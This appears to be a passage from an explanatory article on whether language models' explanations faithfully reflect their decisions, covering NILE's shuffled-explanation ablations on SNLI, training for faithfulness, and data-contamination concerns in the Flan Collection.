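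In an early version of NILE, the classifier could infer from an explanation's wording which label it supported, then check whether that label fit the sentence pair without using the explanation's reasoning. To prevent this, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples with mismatched explanations. For an entailment pair, the classifier was trained to score the pair's own entailment explanation above entailment explanations written for other pairs.

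They then tested both versions on the SNLI development set by removing the explanations, removing the sentence pair, or shuffling the explanations. Shuffling replaces each explanation with one from a different pair with the same label.

| Version | Pair and explanations | Pair only | Explanations only | Pair and shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent, no extra training** | 91.6% | 33.8% | 69.4% | 88.1% |
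| **Aggregate, no extra training** | 91.6% | 33.8% | 74.5% | 89.6% |
| **Append, no extra training** | 91.7% | 91.2% | 72.9% | 88.5% |
| **Independent, extra training** | 91.3% | 33.8% | 46.1% | 35.3% |
| **Aggregate, extra training** | 91.2% | 33.8% | 40.7% | 31.6% |

Without explanations, the append version's accuracy falls by only half a point, so it hardly depends on them. The other versions fall to about a third, which is chance level, but their structure guarantees this because the classifier cannot distinguish the labels when they all come with the same blank explanation.

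Shuffling the explanations is a more informative test. Accuracy falls to chance for the versions with the extra training, but stays near 90% for those without it, even though the shuffled explanations are about different people and events. The versions without the extra training therefore make little use of what the explanations say. The "explanations only" test would have favoured the wrong versions, because a model can predict a label from the wording of an explanation alone.

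The shuffling result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the extra training prepared NILE for almost exactly this test. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge this and warn that the classifier may have learned other biases instead. For example, it could check only that an explanation mentions the same things as the sentence pair, then choose the label from the pair as before. Shuffled explanations would fail this check and bring accuracy down to chance, even if the classifier never assessed the reasoning in an explanation.

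A stricter test would keep the explanation's subject and change only its reasoning. A researcher could replace the explanation about the stick with "Someone who holds a stick is not dressed in black, so they are not empty-handed." The replacement mentions the right things and is still an argument for contradiction, but its reasoning makes no sense. If NILE's confidence in "contradiction" stayed the same, the original reasoning probably had little effect on it.

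NILE's independent and aggregate versions need some text from the explanation generators to choose between labels, but the stated reason may not be the part of that text that affects the choice. The label also depends on how all three explanations compare, so a user who sees only the winning one sees only part of what influenced the decision. The design is still better than one that generates an explanation after choosing the label, because researchers can alter the explanations and observe the effect on the answer.

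### Training for faithfulness directly

Two more recent papers, *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) and *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), take their training signal from the model's own behaviour and do not use human-written explanations as targets.

Human explanations could still show such a model how to write clearly. But a developer who rewarded both faithfulness and similarity to those explanations would have to decide which matters more when the model uses a shortcut that no annotator would mention.

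### Human explanations in general training data

In most of the experiments above, researchers knew which explanations a model had learned from. This is harder to know for a model trained on a mixture of many datasets. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes a public mixture of 1,836 tasks for instruction tuning. The mixture combines three earlier collections with extra data for reasoning, dialogue and programming, and some of its examples include written reasoning. The paper describes these sources in general terms and refers readers to an earlier paper by Chung and colleagues for details, so its description doesn't establish whether e-SNLI, CoS-E or ECQA is in the mixture.

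Written reasoning in a training mixture can have a large effect. When Longpre and colleagues left out the examples with written reasoning, a 3-billion-parameter model's average score on reasoning tasks fell from 35.8 to 28.8. On a set of difficult tasks that were not in the mixture, its score when it reasoned in writing fell from 33.9 to 18.2. Its score on familiar question-answering and inference tasks hardly changed (73.8 to 73.3).

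A model trained on these human explanations may learn the annotators' style, and so may score higher on similarity to the references than an equally good model that explains things in a different style.

The model may also have seen the test items in training. If it remembers the gold label, the reference explanation or both, a high score partly measures memory. Leaving the official test sets out of the training data doesn't fully solve this, because ECQA's test questions overlap heavily with the CoS-E training set. Searching only the training inputs for test questions may also miss some, because Longpre and colleagues reverse some tasks, giving the model the answer and having it write the question.

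Intervention tests are less affected by this problem because they change the input, but a model that has memorized the original item might still repeat its old answer and explanation when a researcher inserts a word. New items with newly written explanations would be a better check. If a model does much worse on these than on equally difficult items from the public datasets, familiarity with the public items probably raised its earlier scores.
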